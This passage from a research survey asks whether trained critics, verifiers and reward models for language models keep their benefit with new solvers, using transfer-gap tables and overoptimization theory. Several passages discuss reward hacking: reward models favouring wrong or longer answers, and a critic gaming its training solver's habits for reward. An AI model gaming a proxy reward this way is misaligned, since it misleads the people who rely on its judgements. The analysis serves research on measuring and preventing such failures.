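The main measure is critique utility, the percentage of revisions that GPT-4 preferred to the first answer, with ties counting as half. GPT-4 also rated each revision from 1 to 10. The figures below are averages over the five critics, before and after training.

| Solver | Utility before | Utility after | Training gain | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 64.6 | 72.4 | +7.8 | +0.19 |
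| LLaMA-2-13B | 72.6 | 80.4 | +7.8 | +0.26 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 69.7 | 80.1 | +10.5 | +0.32 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 67.7 | 80.5 | +12.8 | +0.43 |
| LLaMA-3-70B (held out) | 78.7 | 91.4 | +12.7 | +0.58 |

The average gain is 9.7 points with the four training solvers and 12.7 with the held-out one, a transfer gap of +2.9. The gap is positive for all five critics, ranging from +0.4 to +5.3 points. The held-out solver started with the highest utility, so it had the least room to improve on this measure.

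LLaMA-3-70B gained almost exactly as much as LLaMA-3-8B, the most similar training solver. The gap is positive because the three older LLaMA-2 models gained less, and newer models may be better at using good feedback. A positive gap therefore does not mean that critics work better with solvers they were not trained with.

The study's other critics were trained on a language model's preferences between critiques. They serve as a control for this, because no reviser influenced their reward. They gained 2.4 points on average with the four training solvers and 3.7 with LLaMA-3-70B, so LLaMA-3-70B also benefited more than the training solvers when the critics were not fitted to any reviser.

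The results without a critic give another reason for caution. When LLaMA-3-70B revised its answers without a critique, GPT-4 preferred the revision 87.5% of the time. All five untrained critics lowered that figure, to between 71.4% and 82.9%, and all five trained critics raised it, to between 89.1% and 93.6%. Much of the gain from training therefore came from critics no longer making the revisions worse.

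RCO might transfer better than CTRL or Critique-RL because its critics trained with four solvers, or because one of those solvers, LLaMA-3-8B, was from the same model generation as the held-out solver. Testing whether variety made the difference would require critics trained on 8,000 answers from only one of the four solvers. A harder test would also exclude both LLaMA-3 models from training.

Using GPT-4 as the judge may favour transfer, because a critic that learned to elicit fuller or better-presented answers could improve GPT-4's judgements of any solver without finding more errors. But training the LLaMA-3-8B critic also raised solvers' accuracy, from 58.1% to 71.0% on GSM8K and from 25.4% to 32.3% on MATH, so the critics did help solvers correct real mistakes. These figures combine all five solvers, so LLaMA-3-70B's gain can't be determined from them.

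### RefCritic and unfamiliar answers

*RefCritic* provides evidence about only the critic's verdicts on new solvers. The researchers trained two critics, one from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the other from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and each critic's base model was also its training solver. They then used the second critic, RefCritic-R1, with three larger solvers: QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B.

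The larger solvers wrote many answers to each problem without revising them. RefCritic-R1 discarded the answers it judged wrong, and the most common remaining answer became the final one. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 32 answers per problem, this filtering raised QwQ's accuracy by 1.5 points over an ordinary majority vote and by 1.1 points over having QwQ filter its own answers.

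With the training solver and 64 answers per problem, the trained critic raised accuracy from 62.0% to 68.1%. The untrained critic reached 62.9%, so training added 5.2 points. The researchers did not filter QwQ's answers with the untrained version of RefCritic-R1, so the gain from training can't be calculated for QwQ. QwQ's smaller improvement might reflect a transfer gap, a stronger solver's errors being harder to detect, or the smaller number of votes. The 2025 examination has only 30 problems, so 1.5 points is less than half a problem.

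ProcessBench is a broader test of unfamiliar errors, with mathematical solutions from many models. The critic must find the first wrong step in each solution, if there is one. The score is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. Training raised this score from 49.7 to 68.0 for the Qwen2.5 critic and from 68.8 to 77.1 for RefCritic-R1. Both improved on all four parts of the benchmark, which range from grade-school to olympiad problems, although neither had trained on labels for individual steps.

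These large gains count against the idea that a critic trained with one solver learns only that solver's errors. But the critics may have improved partly by learning to reason at greater length. The Qwen2.5 critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during reinforcement learning, and its final score of 68.0 only about matched the 68.8 that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached with no critic training. More thorough checking would help with answers from any solver, and the critic could still be better at catching its own solver's mistakes. The size of any such advantage is unknown, because the published scores don't separate solutions by the solver that produced them, and there is no comparable score for the training solver's solutions.

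In a table of results on programming and science questions, the labels of two critics appear to have been swapped, so each critic probably worked with its usual solver rather than a new one. The table lists RefCritic-R1 under the Qwen2.5 solver and the Qwen2.5 critic under the R1 solver. However, the paper's text attributes the improvement from 51.0% to 54.1% in programming to RefCritic-R1, while the table lists it for the Qwen2.5 critic.

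### The results side by side

The next table lists the training gains and transfer gaps, including the earlier result for CTRL. The gains are in percentage points, except for RCO's ratings. "Unknown" marks a gain that cannot be calculated from the published results.

| Critic | Training solver | New solver | Measure | Gain with training solver | Gain with new solver | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
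| CTRL | Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-4o | Correct programs, one round | +1.82 | +0.66 | −1.16 |
| CTRL, version by Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Distill | MATH accuracy | +2.02 | +0.20 | −1.82 |
| The same | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | MATH accuracy | +2.02 | +0.20 | −1.82 |
| Critique-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Distill | MATH accuracy | +6.56 | +1.00 | −5.56 |
| Critique-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | MATH accuracy | +6.56 | +1.14 | −5.42 |
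| Critique-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Distill | MATH verdicts | +17.61 | +9.60 | −8.01 |
| Critique-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | MATH verdicts | +17.61 | +9.00 | −8.61 |
| Critique-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Distill | TheoremQA accuracy | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Critique-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | TheoremQA accuracy | +0.9 | +1.9 | +1.0 |
| RCO | Four Llama models | LLaMA-3-70B | Critique utility | +9.7 | +12.7 | +2.9 |
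| RCO | Four Llama models | LLaMA-3-70B | Rating out of 10 | +0.30 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| TAISCORE | Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Writing score after DPO | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| RefCritic-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B | AIME 2025, filtered vote | +5.2 | Unknown | Unknown |

The gaps are not comparable between studies, because a point of accuracy on MATH means something different from a point of critique utility. Critique-RL also has the largest negative gaps partly because it had the largest gains to lose. As a share of the gain with the training solver, the loss was 64% for CTRL with GPT-4o, and 85% and 83% for Critique-RL's accuracy on MATH. These shares do not measure overfitting either, since most of Critique-RL's loss would be expected with solvers that give fewer wrong answers.

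In all of these tests, the new solver was more capable than the training solver or solvers, or at least more accurate before any critique. This was true even in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where critics trained with 3- and 4-billion-parameter solvers critiqued an 8-billion-parameter one. The tests therefore can't separate the effect of overfitting from the difficulty of helping a strong solver. Pairing the trained Critique-RL critic with Qwen2.5-3B would help separate them, because that solver scores 36.9% on MATH before critique and so makes plenty of errors for the critic to find.

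Some of the missing results would take little work to obtain. For RefCritic-R1, the researchers would only need to filter QwQ's existing answers with the untrained critic. For TAISCORE, Kim and colleagues would need to run the untrained Qwen3-8B critic through the same DPO procedure, then test the untrained and trained critics with Qwen3-4B as the solver.

RL4F, the oldest of these methods, would also need to be tested with a new solver. Akyürek and colleagues trained a critic less than 1/200 the size of GPT-3 and report relative improvements of up to 10% in text-similarity measures over other ways of producing critiques, such as supervised training, retrieval and prompting. They measured those improvements with the same GPT-3 whose revisions had supplied the reward, so the results provide no evidence of transfer. They wanted a critic for models that users can reach only through a provider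 and cannot retrain. Providers regularly replace such models, so a critic built for one may soon have to work with another.

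## How trained verifiers and reward models have performed on new generators

A verifier judges answers but gives no advice, so its results don't depend on a reviser. Tests of trained verifiers on new solvers (usually called generators or policies in papers on this subject) can therefore isolate whether the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones transfers. Reward models, which score answers instead of giving a verdict, provide similar evidence.

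### A verifier that writes tests

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to repair software and check its own repairs. For each problem, the model writes a patch to the program's code and a test, which serves as the verifier and accepts any patch that passes. The problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects. The researchers trained on 230 and kept 270 for evaluation.

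A model that misreads an issue may write a test with the same misreading, and its faulty patch then passes. To discourage this, the training runs each test on a collection of wrong patches. Fixed rules alter the model's own patch, for instance by shifting a boundary or changing a value, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes subtler variants. The model's other attempts at the same issue supply more candidates. The benchmark's tests then determine which candidates are actually wrong, and these form the set $S$. If the model's test detects the subset $K$, the reward for verification is

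$$
V=\frac{|K|}{|S|}+0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[K=S]+h .
$$

The last term, $h$, is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch from the model, −0.25 if it rejects a right one, and 0 if its verdict is correct. A test that detects six of eight wrong patches but accepts the model's wrong patch scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Detecting all eight and judging the model's patch correctly scores the maximum of 1.5. A detection counts only if an assertion (a line stating what the result should be) fails, so a test can't earn credit by crashing.

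Every wrong patch in this stage is either one the model wrote or an altered version of one it wrote. The training therefore has a single generator, although the alterations may include mistakes that this generator would never make.

Mohsin and colleagues compared verifiers by having each one judge the same set of labelled patches from several generators. The untrained model's tests rejected 70.0% of the wrong patches and accepted 68.0% of the right ones. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised both rates, to 87.4% and 80.0%, so the verifier did not simply become stricter. Part of the improvement came from learning to write better patches, since reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct patches also raised the rates, to 78.0% and 74.0%.

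### A falling detection rate without overfitting

A second comparison groups the wrong patches by source, ranging from the kinds of alteration used in training to mistakes by unrelated generators. The table shows the percentage of wrong patches each version of the verifier rejected.

| Source of the wrong patches | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Total training gain |
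|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration rules used in training | 72 | 80 | 91 | +19 |
| Alteration rules kept out of training | 64 | 73 | 84 | +20 |
| Variants by a model kept out of training | 58 | 68 | 79 | +21 |
| Natural errors by independent generators | 51 | 62 | 74 | +23 |

The last two rows are the closest to a change of solver. The trained verifier falls from 91% to 74%, but the untrained verifier, which could not have overfit to any of these sources because it wasn't trained on them, falls further, from 72% to 51%. Natural errors by other generators are evidently harder to detect, with or without training. The training gain grows from 19 to 23 points, so the transfer gap is +4. Reinforcement learning alone added 11 points on each of the first three sources and 12 on the last.

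The result looks less favourable when measured as a share of the errors that the untrained verifier missed. Training cut the miss rate by 68% on familiar alterations (from 28% to 9%) but by only 47% on natural errors (from 49% to 26%). It multiplied the odds of rejection by 3.9 on familiar alterations, 3.0 on new rules, and 2.7 on each of the last two sources. The verifier may therefore have learned the familiar alterations somewhat better than the rest. Even so, most of the gain carried over, and it shrank very little further between artificial variants and natural errors.

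That last step switches to natural errors and to independent generators at the same time. A row for natural errors by the training generator would separate the two effects. Mohsin and colleagues break down the acceptance rate for correct patches by source only for the fully trained verifier, where it stays between 76% and 80%. Overall acceptance rose on the shared bank, so the gains probably do not come from rejecting more patches of every kind. It is unclear why the same verifier rejected 87.4% of wrong patches on that bank but only 74% here, when both sets contain natural errors by several generators.

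The gain may have transferred so well because the untrained model had a general weakness. Its median test contained no assertions, compared with 11 after training. Many of its rejections must therefore have come from tests that crashed, and learning to check results would help against any generator's mistakes. The mix of wrong patches in training also mattered, since detection on new variants depended on which model wrote them.

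The verdict also comes from running the patched program, so a generator's style does not directly influence it. Style can directly influence a critic that reads an answer and writes its opinion. These results are therefore good evidence that practice on one generator's errors can improve detection of others, but they provide little evidence about whether critics rely on a solver's phrasing.

#### Exchanging generators and verifiers

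Mohsin and colleagues also paired trained and untrained generators with trained and untrained verifiers, using the four-cell design described earlier with a verifier in place of the critic. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved.

| Generator | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier | Training gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.9 | 36.5 | +4.6 |
| Trained | 38.5 | 43.0 | +4.5 |

The trained verifier helps both generators about equally. The reported interaction, which is the second gain minus the first, is −0.1 points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 2.4). If the trained generator counts as the training solver, the transfer gap is +0.1 points (−2.4 to 2.6). At the lower end of that interval, the verifier would lose about half of its benefit when paired with the untrained generator, and the experiment is too small to exclude a loss of that size.

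The untrained generator is also an earlier version of the trained one, and it wrote the solutions that the supervised stage taught the model to imitate, so it isn't really new. The swap tests whether the verifier depends on the latest patterns in its paired generator's output, which is easier to pass than a test with an unrelated model. The figures for the two matched pairs are also the agent's ordinary first-attempt success rates. If the researchers ran the mixed pairs under a different procedure, the interaction would partly reflect that difference.

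The error-source comparison and the swap both come from one preprint and one base model.

### Reward models that train another policy

A reward model can also transfer by helping to train a model whose answers it has never scored. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, with a reward model they had improved using answers from a single policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method alternates between two steps. In the first, the reward model ranks the policy's answers, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The second step trains the reward model to score the updated policy's answers above those from before the update, on the assumption that the newer answers are better. They discard pairs where the old reward model scores the earlier answer much higher.

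They then used each version of the reward model to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had played no part in the process. They measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Reward model used to train Mistral-7B | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
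|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Original | 42.0 | 42.8 |
| After one update on Llama's answers | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| After two updates on Llama's answers | 46.8 | 51.0 |

The two updates raised the length-controlled rate by 4.8 points over the original reward model, so learning from Llama's answers also made the reward model more useful for Mistral.

The second update added 6.0 points to the raw win rate but only 1.3 to the length-controlled win rate. The reward model had probably learned to favour longer answers, which Mistral then wrote. A reward model's biases can transfer to a new generator as easily as its skills, and the raw win rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

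The gain with Llama itself is harder to measure. After two rounds of training, Llama reached 54.1% when Shi and colleagues updated the reward model between rounds and 43.4% under ordinary iterative DPO, which kept it fixed. However, the run with the updated reward model was already 4.8 points ahead after the first round, before any update. The update could therefore explain about 5.9 points of the gain, compared with 3.5 for Mistral with the same once-updated reward model. The implied transfer gap of −2.4 points is only a rough estimate, because the two Llama runs also differed in their data and in how the researchers chose the final model.

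*HumblePRM* (2026), a newer study, trains vision-language models to abstain when a situation is ambiguous. It reuses reward models built on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to train a larger model from a different family, Google's Gemma 4 E4B. With the process reward model, which scores each step of an answer, Gemma's score on ambiguous images rose from 58.97% to 63.59%. With the outcome reward model, which scores only the whole answer, it fell to 55.42%. On clear images, Gemma's score rose by 2.5 to 3.1 points with either reward model.

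*HumblePRM* reports that when two reward models from the same family supervised a new policy, Gemma, only one of them helped on ambiguous images, as had happened with a Qwen policy. Since Gemma was new to both reward models, unfamiliarity with it can't by itself explain the difference. A reward model's performance on a new generator may depend as much on what it learned to score as on whose answers it learned from.

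### Process rewards and the model that finishes the solution

Earlier work on mathematics was less encouraging. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained process reward models on solutions from one generator, then used them to choose among solutions from a stronger generator.

Their labels depend on the generator in two ways. It writes the solutions, and it also continues each partial solution 16 times to show whether the steps so far can lead to the right answer. If $R_j$ is 1 when continuation $j$ is right and 0 otherwise, the label for a step is

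$$
r=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}e^{\eta R_j}\right).
$$

The setting $\eta$ controls how much weight successes receive. If a quarter of the continuations succeed, a plain average gives the step 0.25, while this formula with $\eta=2$ gives about 0.48. Either way, a step gets a high label only if this generator can succeed from there. The training solver has a similar double role in CTRL.

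At test time, a generator writes up to 64 solutions to a problem. The reward model scores each solution by its worst step and picks the highest-scoring one. The table shows the main method's accuracy on MATH-500. The last column divides the gain by the share of problems the generator gets wrong with a single answer.

| Source of training data | Generator in the test | One answer | Best of 4 | Best of 64 | Gain from best of 64 | Share of wrong answers |
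|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | The same | 29.4 | 34.8 | 41.3 | +11.9 | 17% |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0 | 52.6 | 57.0 | +6.0 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | The same | 42.8 | 50.8 | 53.5 | +10.7 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.4 | +4.2 | 12% |

The reward models still helped the new generators, but by about half as much or less. Adjusting for how many answers were wrong narrows the difference without removing it.

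Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model may reflect only the weaker generator's behaviour. It gives low scores to steps from which the weaker generator usually fails, even if a stronger one can reach the correct answer from them. A solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, so one such step is enough to give a correct solution a low score.

This explanation is plausible, but the stronger generators' errors may also have been harder for any reward model to detect. The researchers could have checked this, since they trained one reward model on Mistral's solutions and another on DeepSeek's, but they report no generator tested with both. If the DeepSeek-trained model had helped DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL much more than the Mistral-trained one did, the source of the training data would be the more likely cause.

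On GSM8K, with Mistral as the generator, the accuracy of their outcome reward model rose from 84.2% with four candidates to 88.1% with 64. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, it peaked at 89.1% with eight candidates and then fell to 88.1% with 64, about the same as with a single answer. The weak model's inability to finish a solution can't explain this drop, because the outcome reward model's labels involve no continuations. Either the reward model had learned signs of failure specific to Mistral, or DeepSeek's wrong solutions were more convincing.

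The researchers also report reward hacking, which here means that accuracy stalls or falls as the number of candidates grows. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model scores highest. With OpenMath2 as the generator, the main method's accuracy was 70.4% with both eight and 64 candidates. A version that used plain averages as labels fell from 69.3% with 16 candidates to 68.3% with 64.

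Reward hacking also appeared with familiar generators. A smaller reward model, trained and tested on Mistral's solutions, peaked at 37.0% with 16 candidates and dropped to 36.3% with 64, so a stall alone doesn't show that the generator is new.

#### Scores that are too low or too high

A recent analysis separates a reward model's own mistakes from the effect of changing the generator. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write $r$ for the score of a partial solution, $q_1$ for the probability that the model behind the training labels would finish it correctly, and $q_2$ for the same probability with the new model. The error in the score is then

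$$
r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).
$$

The first bracket is the reward model's error, measured against the standard it learned. The second is the difference in ability between the two models. If the new model is stronger, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the second bracket is negative and scores tend to be too low. If it is weaker, scores tend to be too high.

Qiao and colleagues found the second kind of error in problems that combine text and images. They trained a reward model based on InternVL3-8B, then had a much smaller model, InternVL2.5-2B, continue partial solutions 16 times each. The reward model's scores averaged higher than the smaller model's success rate. The gap appeared on a kind of geometry problem covered in the training data and was larger on MathVision, a benchmark outside the training data. When the original model supplied the labels for new problems, errors on familiar material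 centred on zero.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled because the researchers used different problem sets for the two conditions. Scoring the same partial solutions against both models' success rates would measure the second bracket directly. The overestimation has some independent support, since Qiao and colleagues credit two other groups with observing it first.

Even a perfect reward model would show this second kind of error, because the right score for a step differs between generators. A step may contain no mistake and still leave a weak model with a calculation it can't complete. A process reward model trained on labels that depend on the generator is therefore like a critic whose advice suits one reviser. If it performs poorly with a new generator, it may be missing errors, or it may only be misjudging what that generator can do next. A benchmark such as ProcessBench tests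 only for missed errors, because the task is to find the first wrong step, regardless of which model would continue from it.

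## The parallel with reward-model overoptimization

When Zhang and colleagues let a reward model choose among more and more solutions, accuracy sometimes stalled or fell. This is overoptimization, in which the learned score keeps rising but true quality does not. A critic trained with one solver may have this problem in two ways. Like the reward model, it learns to judge one model's answers and may then have to judge another's, so it should judge unfamiliar answers less well. Like a policy, it trains against a reward, in this case one that depends on how one solver revises, so too much training can make it less useful to new solvers.

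### Gold and proxy scores

Overoptimization is hard to measure with human judges because the measurements require a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a GPT-3 policy. They used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized the policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

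Optimisation against the proxy took two forms. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are the reward used to train the policy.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic (with 30,000 candidates, the proxy picked a better answer, about a pothole), but averages over many questions form smooth curves.

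The curves depend on how far optimisation has moved the policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the new policy's answers, the logarithm of how much likelier it is to write them than the original policy. Gao and colleagues use its square root, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The gold scores fit

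$$
R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),
$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{best-of-}n:&\quad \alpha-2\beta d=0 &&\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\quad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta};\\
\text{reinforcement learning:}&\quad \alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0 &&\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\quad R^*=\beta d^*.
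\end{aligned}
$$

With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=2.5$, a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates.

| Candidates | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first ten candidates produce most of the gain, and the decline after the peak is slow. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

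Two effects separate the gold score from the proxy score. The first is noise. If the proxy score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$
\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat{x}]=\hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.
$$

With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality. This noise slows the rise in the gold score but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the second effect, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

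Later work supports the general shape of the curves more strongly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about as well.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. In its theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it increases the achievable gain by at most about 41%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this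 formula well, although a plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

### The critic as a reward model

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain formally why a reward model trained on one policy's answers is less reliable on another's. Let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the loss of a reward model with weights $\theta$ on answers by policy $\pi$. Training on the original policy $\pi_1$ leads towards the weights $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_{\pi_1}$. After the policy has changed to $\pi_i$, the best weights are the $\theta^*$ that minimise $L_{\pi_i}$, so by definition

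$$
L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ)\ge L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*).
$$

More data from $\pi_1$ brings the estimate closer to $\theta^\circ$, which is generally the wrong target, so the estimate is statistically inconsistent. The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent the true preferences exactly, so it has to trade accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others.

The same reasoning applies to a critic's verdicts. If a critic could judge every answer correctly with one set of weights, and A's answers covered every kind of error, the choice of solver would matter little in the long run. A critic with limited capacity will prioritize judging the errors A makes, and training it on A's answers to more problems won't correct this.

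Ackermann and colleagues correct the mismatch with importance weights. For a problem $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the weight is

$$
w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.
$$

If the new policy is twice as likely to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. Weighting the old data this way makes its average loss match the loss on the new policy's answers, without new samples or labels. For a critic that judges single answers, the weight would be $\pi_B(y'\mid x)/\pi_A(y'\mid x)$.

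The correction suits a policy that drifts gradually better than it suits a solver swap. Two unrelated solvers can assign very different probabilities to the same answer, which can make the weights very large. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the excess loss grows in proportion to the largest weight, and its sampling term shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes a hundred times as much data. Weighting also can't supply an error that is missing from A's answers, and it requires both solvers' probabilities for each answer, which a closed model's provider may not release.

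#### The measured effect of retraining

Ackermann and colleagues tested their method on summarization, again with a gold reward model as the judge. A 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary training, and 73.6% of the time when they retrained the reward model twice during training.

It is less clear how much the importance weights contributed. Each time the researchers retrained the reward model, they also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a comparison with a single random seed, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%, moving only the reference point raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The remaining 4.2-point difference is not large compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.9 points in the main experiment.

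The weights were also nearly equal. To reduce their variance, the researchers capped them at 10 and raised them to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight was then about 1.002, and a pair that the new policy was a million times less likely to write than the old one still had a weight of 0.986. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would show whether the weighting mattered. The inconsistency argument doesn't depend on the result, but the existing experiment is better evidence for refreshing the training setup than for reweighting old data.

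*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) also addresses the problem that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Its method gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and updates a small part of the reward model at every step. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points.

The trained verifiers described earlier only partly fit the comparison. Zhang and colleagues' reward models helped new generators less, but the training gain of Mohsin and colleagues' verifier carried over to new generators.

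### The critic as a policy

In the second comparison, the critic is the policy, its critiques are the outputs, and the fixed solver is part of the reward. CTRL rewards a critique when Qwen2.5-Coder uses it to produce a passing program, so one solver's success at revision is a proxy for the critique's quality.

Kim and colleagues also trained critics with two simpler rewards, one for the quality of the critique and one for the improvement in the revision. The first averages six ratings of the critique, including whether it is specific, faithful and important, and ignores any revision. For the second, a judge who never sees the critique gives 1 if the revision is better than the first answer, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. CTRL's reward is of this second kind, but uses tests instead of a judge. Because these two rewards depend only on the answers, they can't distinguish a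 critique that identified the fault from one that happened to prompt a better attempt.

A critic could exploit the habits of its training solver. Suppose that Qwen2.5-Coder, when told that its program is too slow, tends to start again with a simpler and more reliable method. The critic would then earn rewards for complaining about speed even when the real fault was a misread condition. GRPO compares critiques of the same answer, which cancels any benefit they all share, such as the chance of a second attempt, but not the benefit of wording that this solver responds to especially well.

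#### The predicted curve

If critics behave like the policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gain with the training solver should keep rising during training, while the gain with a held-out solver should peak and then fall. As an invented example, suppose that at distance $d$ from the starting critic, the gain is $g_A(d)=3d$ percentage points with the training solver and $g_B(d)=d(2-0.4d)$ percentage points with the held-out solver.

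| Distance $d$ | Gain with training solver | Gain with held-out solver | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.4 | −3.6 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −5.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 1.6 | −10.4 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | −15.0 |

The transfer gap is negative from the start and widens throughout, even while training is still helping the held-out solver. A negative gap therefore doesn't by itself show overoptimization in this sense, which requires the held-out gain to stop rising. Testing only the finished critic can't show this either. The held-out gain is 1.6 points at both $d=1$ and $d=4$, but more training would raise it at $d=1$ and lower it at $d=4$.

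The fall in held-out gain also needs a separate explanation. If the critic's habits helped only the training solver and had no effect on others, the held-out gain would stay flat. For it to fall, those habits must replace advice that other solvers could use, or lead those solvers to make harmful changes.

No published work appears to have measured this curve for a critic, so it remains a prediction. The closest results compare critics before and after training. With Critique-RL, both new solvers did better on competition mathematics after the critic's reinforcement learning than before it, so any decline had not erased the gain. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did worse with CTRL's trained critic than with the untrained one. That critic may have been trained past its peak, or its advice to GPT-4o may have worsened from the first training step.

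Two studies of models that write advice rather than critiques offer a looser comparison. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to study another model's mistakes and write one reusable prompt to prevent them. The reward was the accuracy of a single fixed model, gpt-oss-20b, with no KL penalty. On Enigmata, a puzzle collection, the trained model's prompts raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 16.8 points over a baseline prompt. They raised the accuracy of the larger gpt-oss-120b by 12.3 points and that of gpt-5-nano by 1.2, but slightly lowered the average for three other models.

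Fitting to one model would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The untrained prompt writer had already gained 5.5 points on gpt-oss-20b, so not all of the benefit came from training. The other models may also have had less need of a better prompt. The figures come from the end of training, so they do not show whether the gains on other models were higher earlier.

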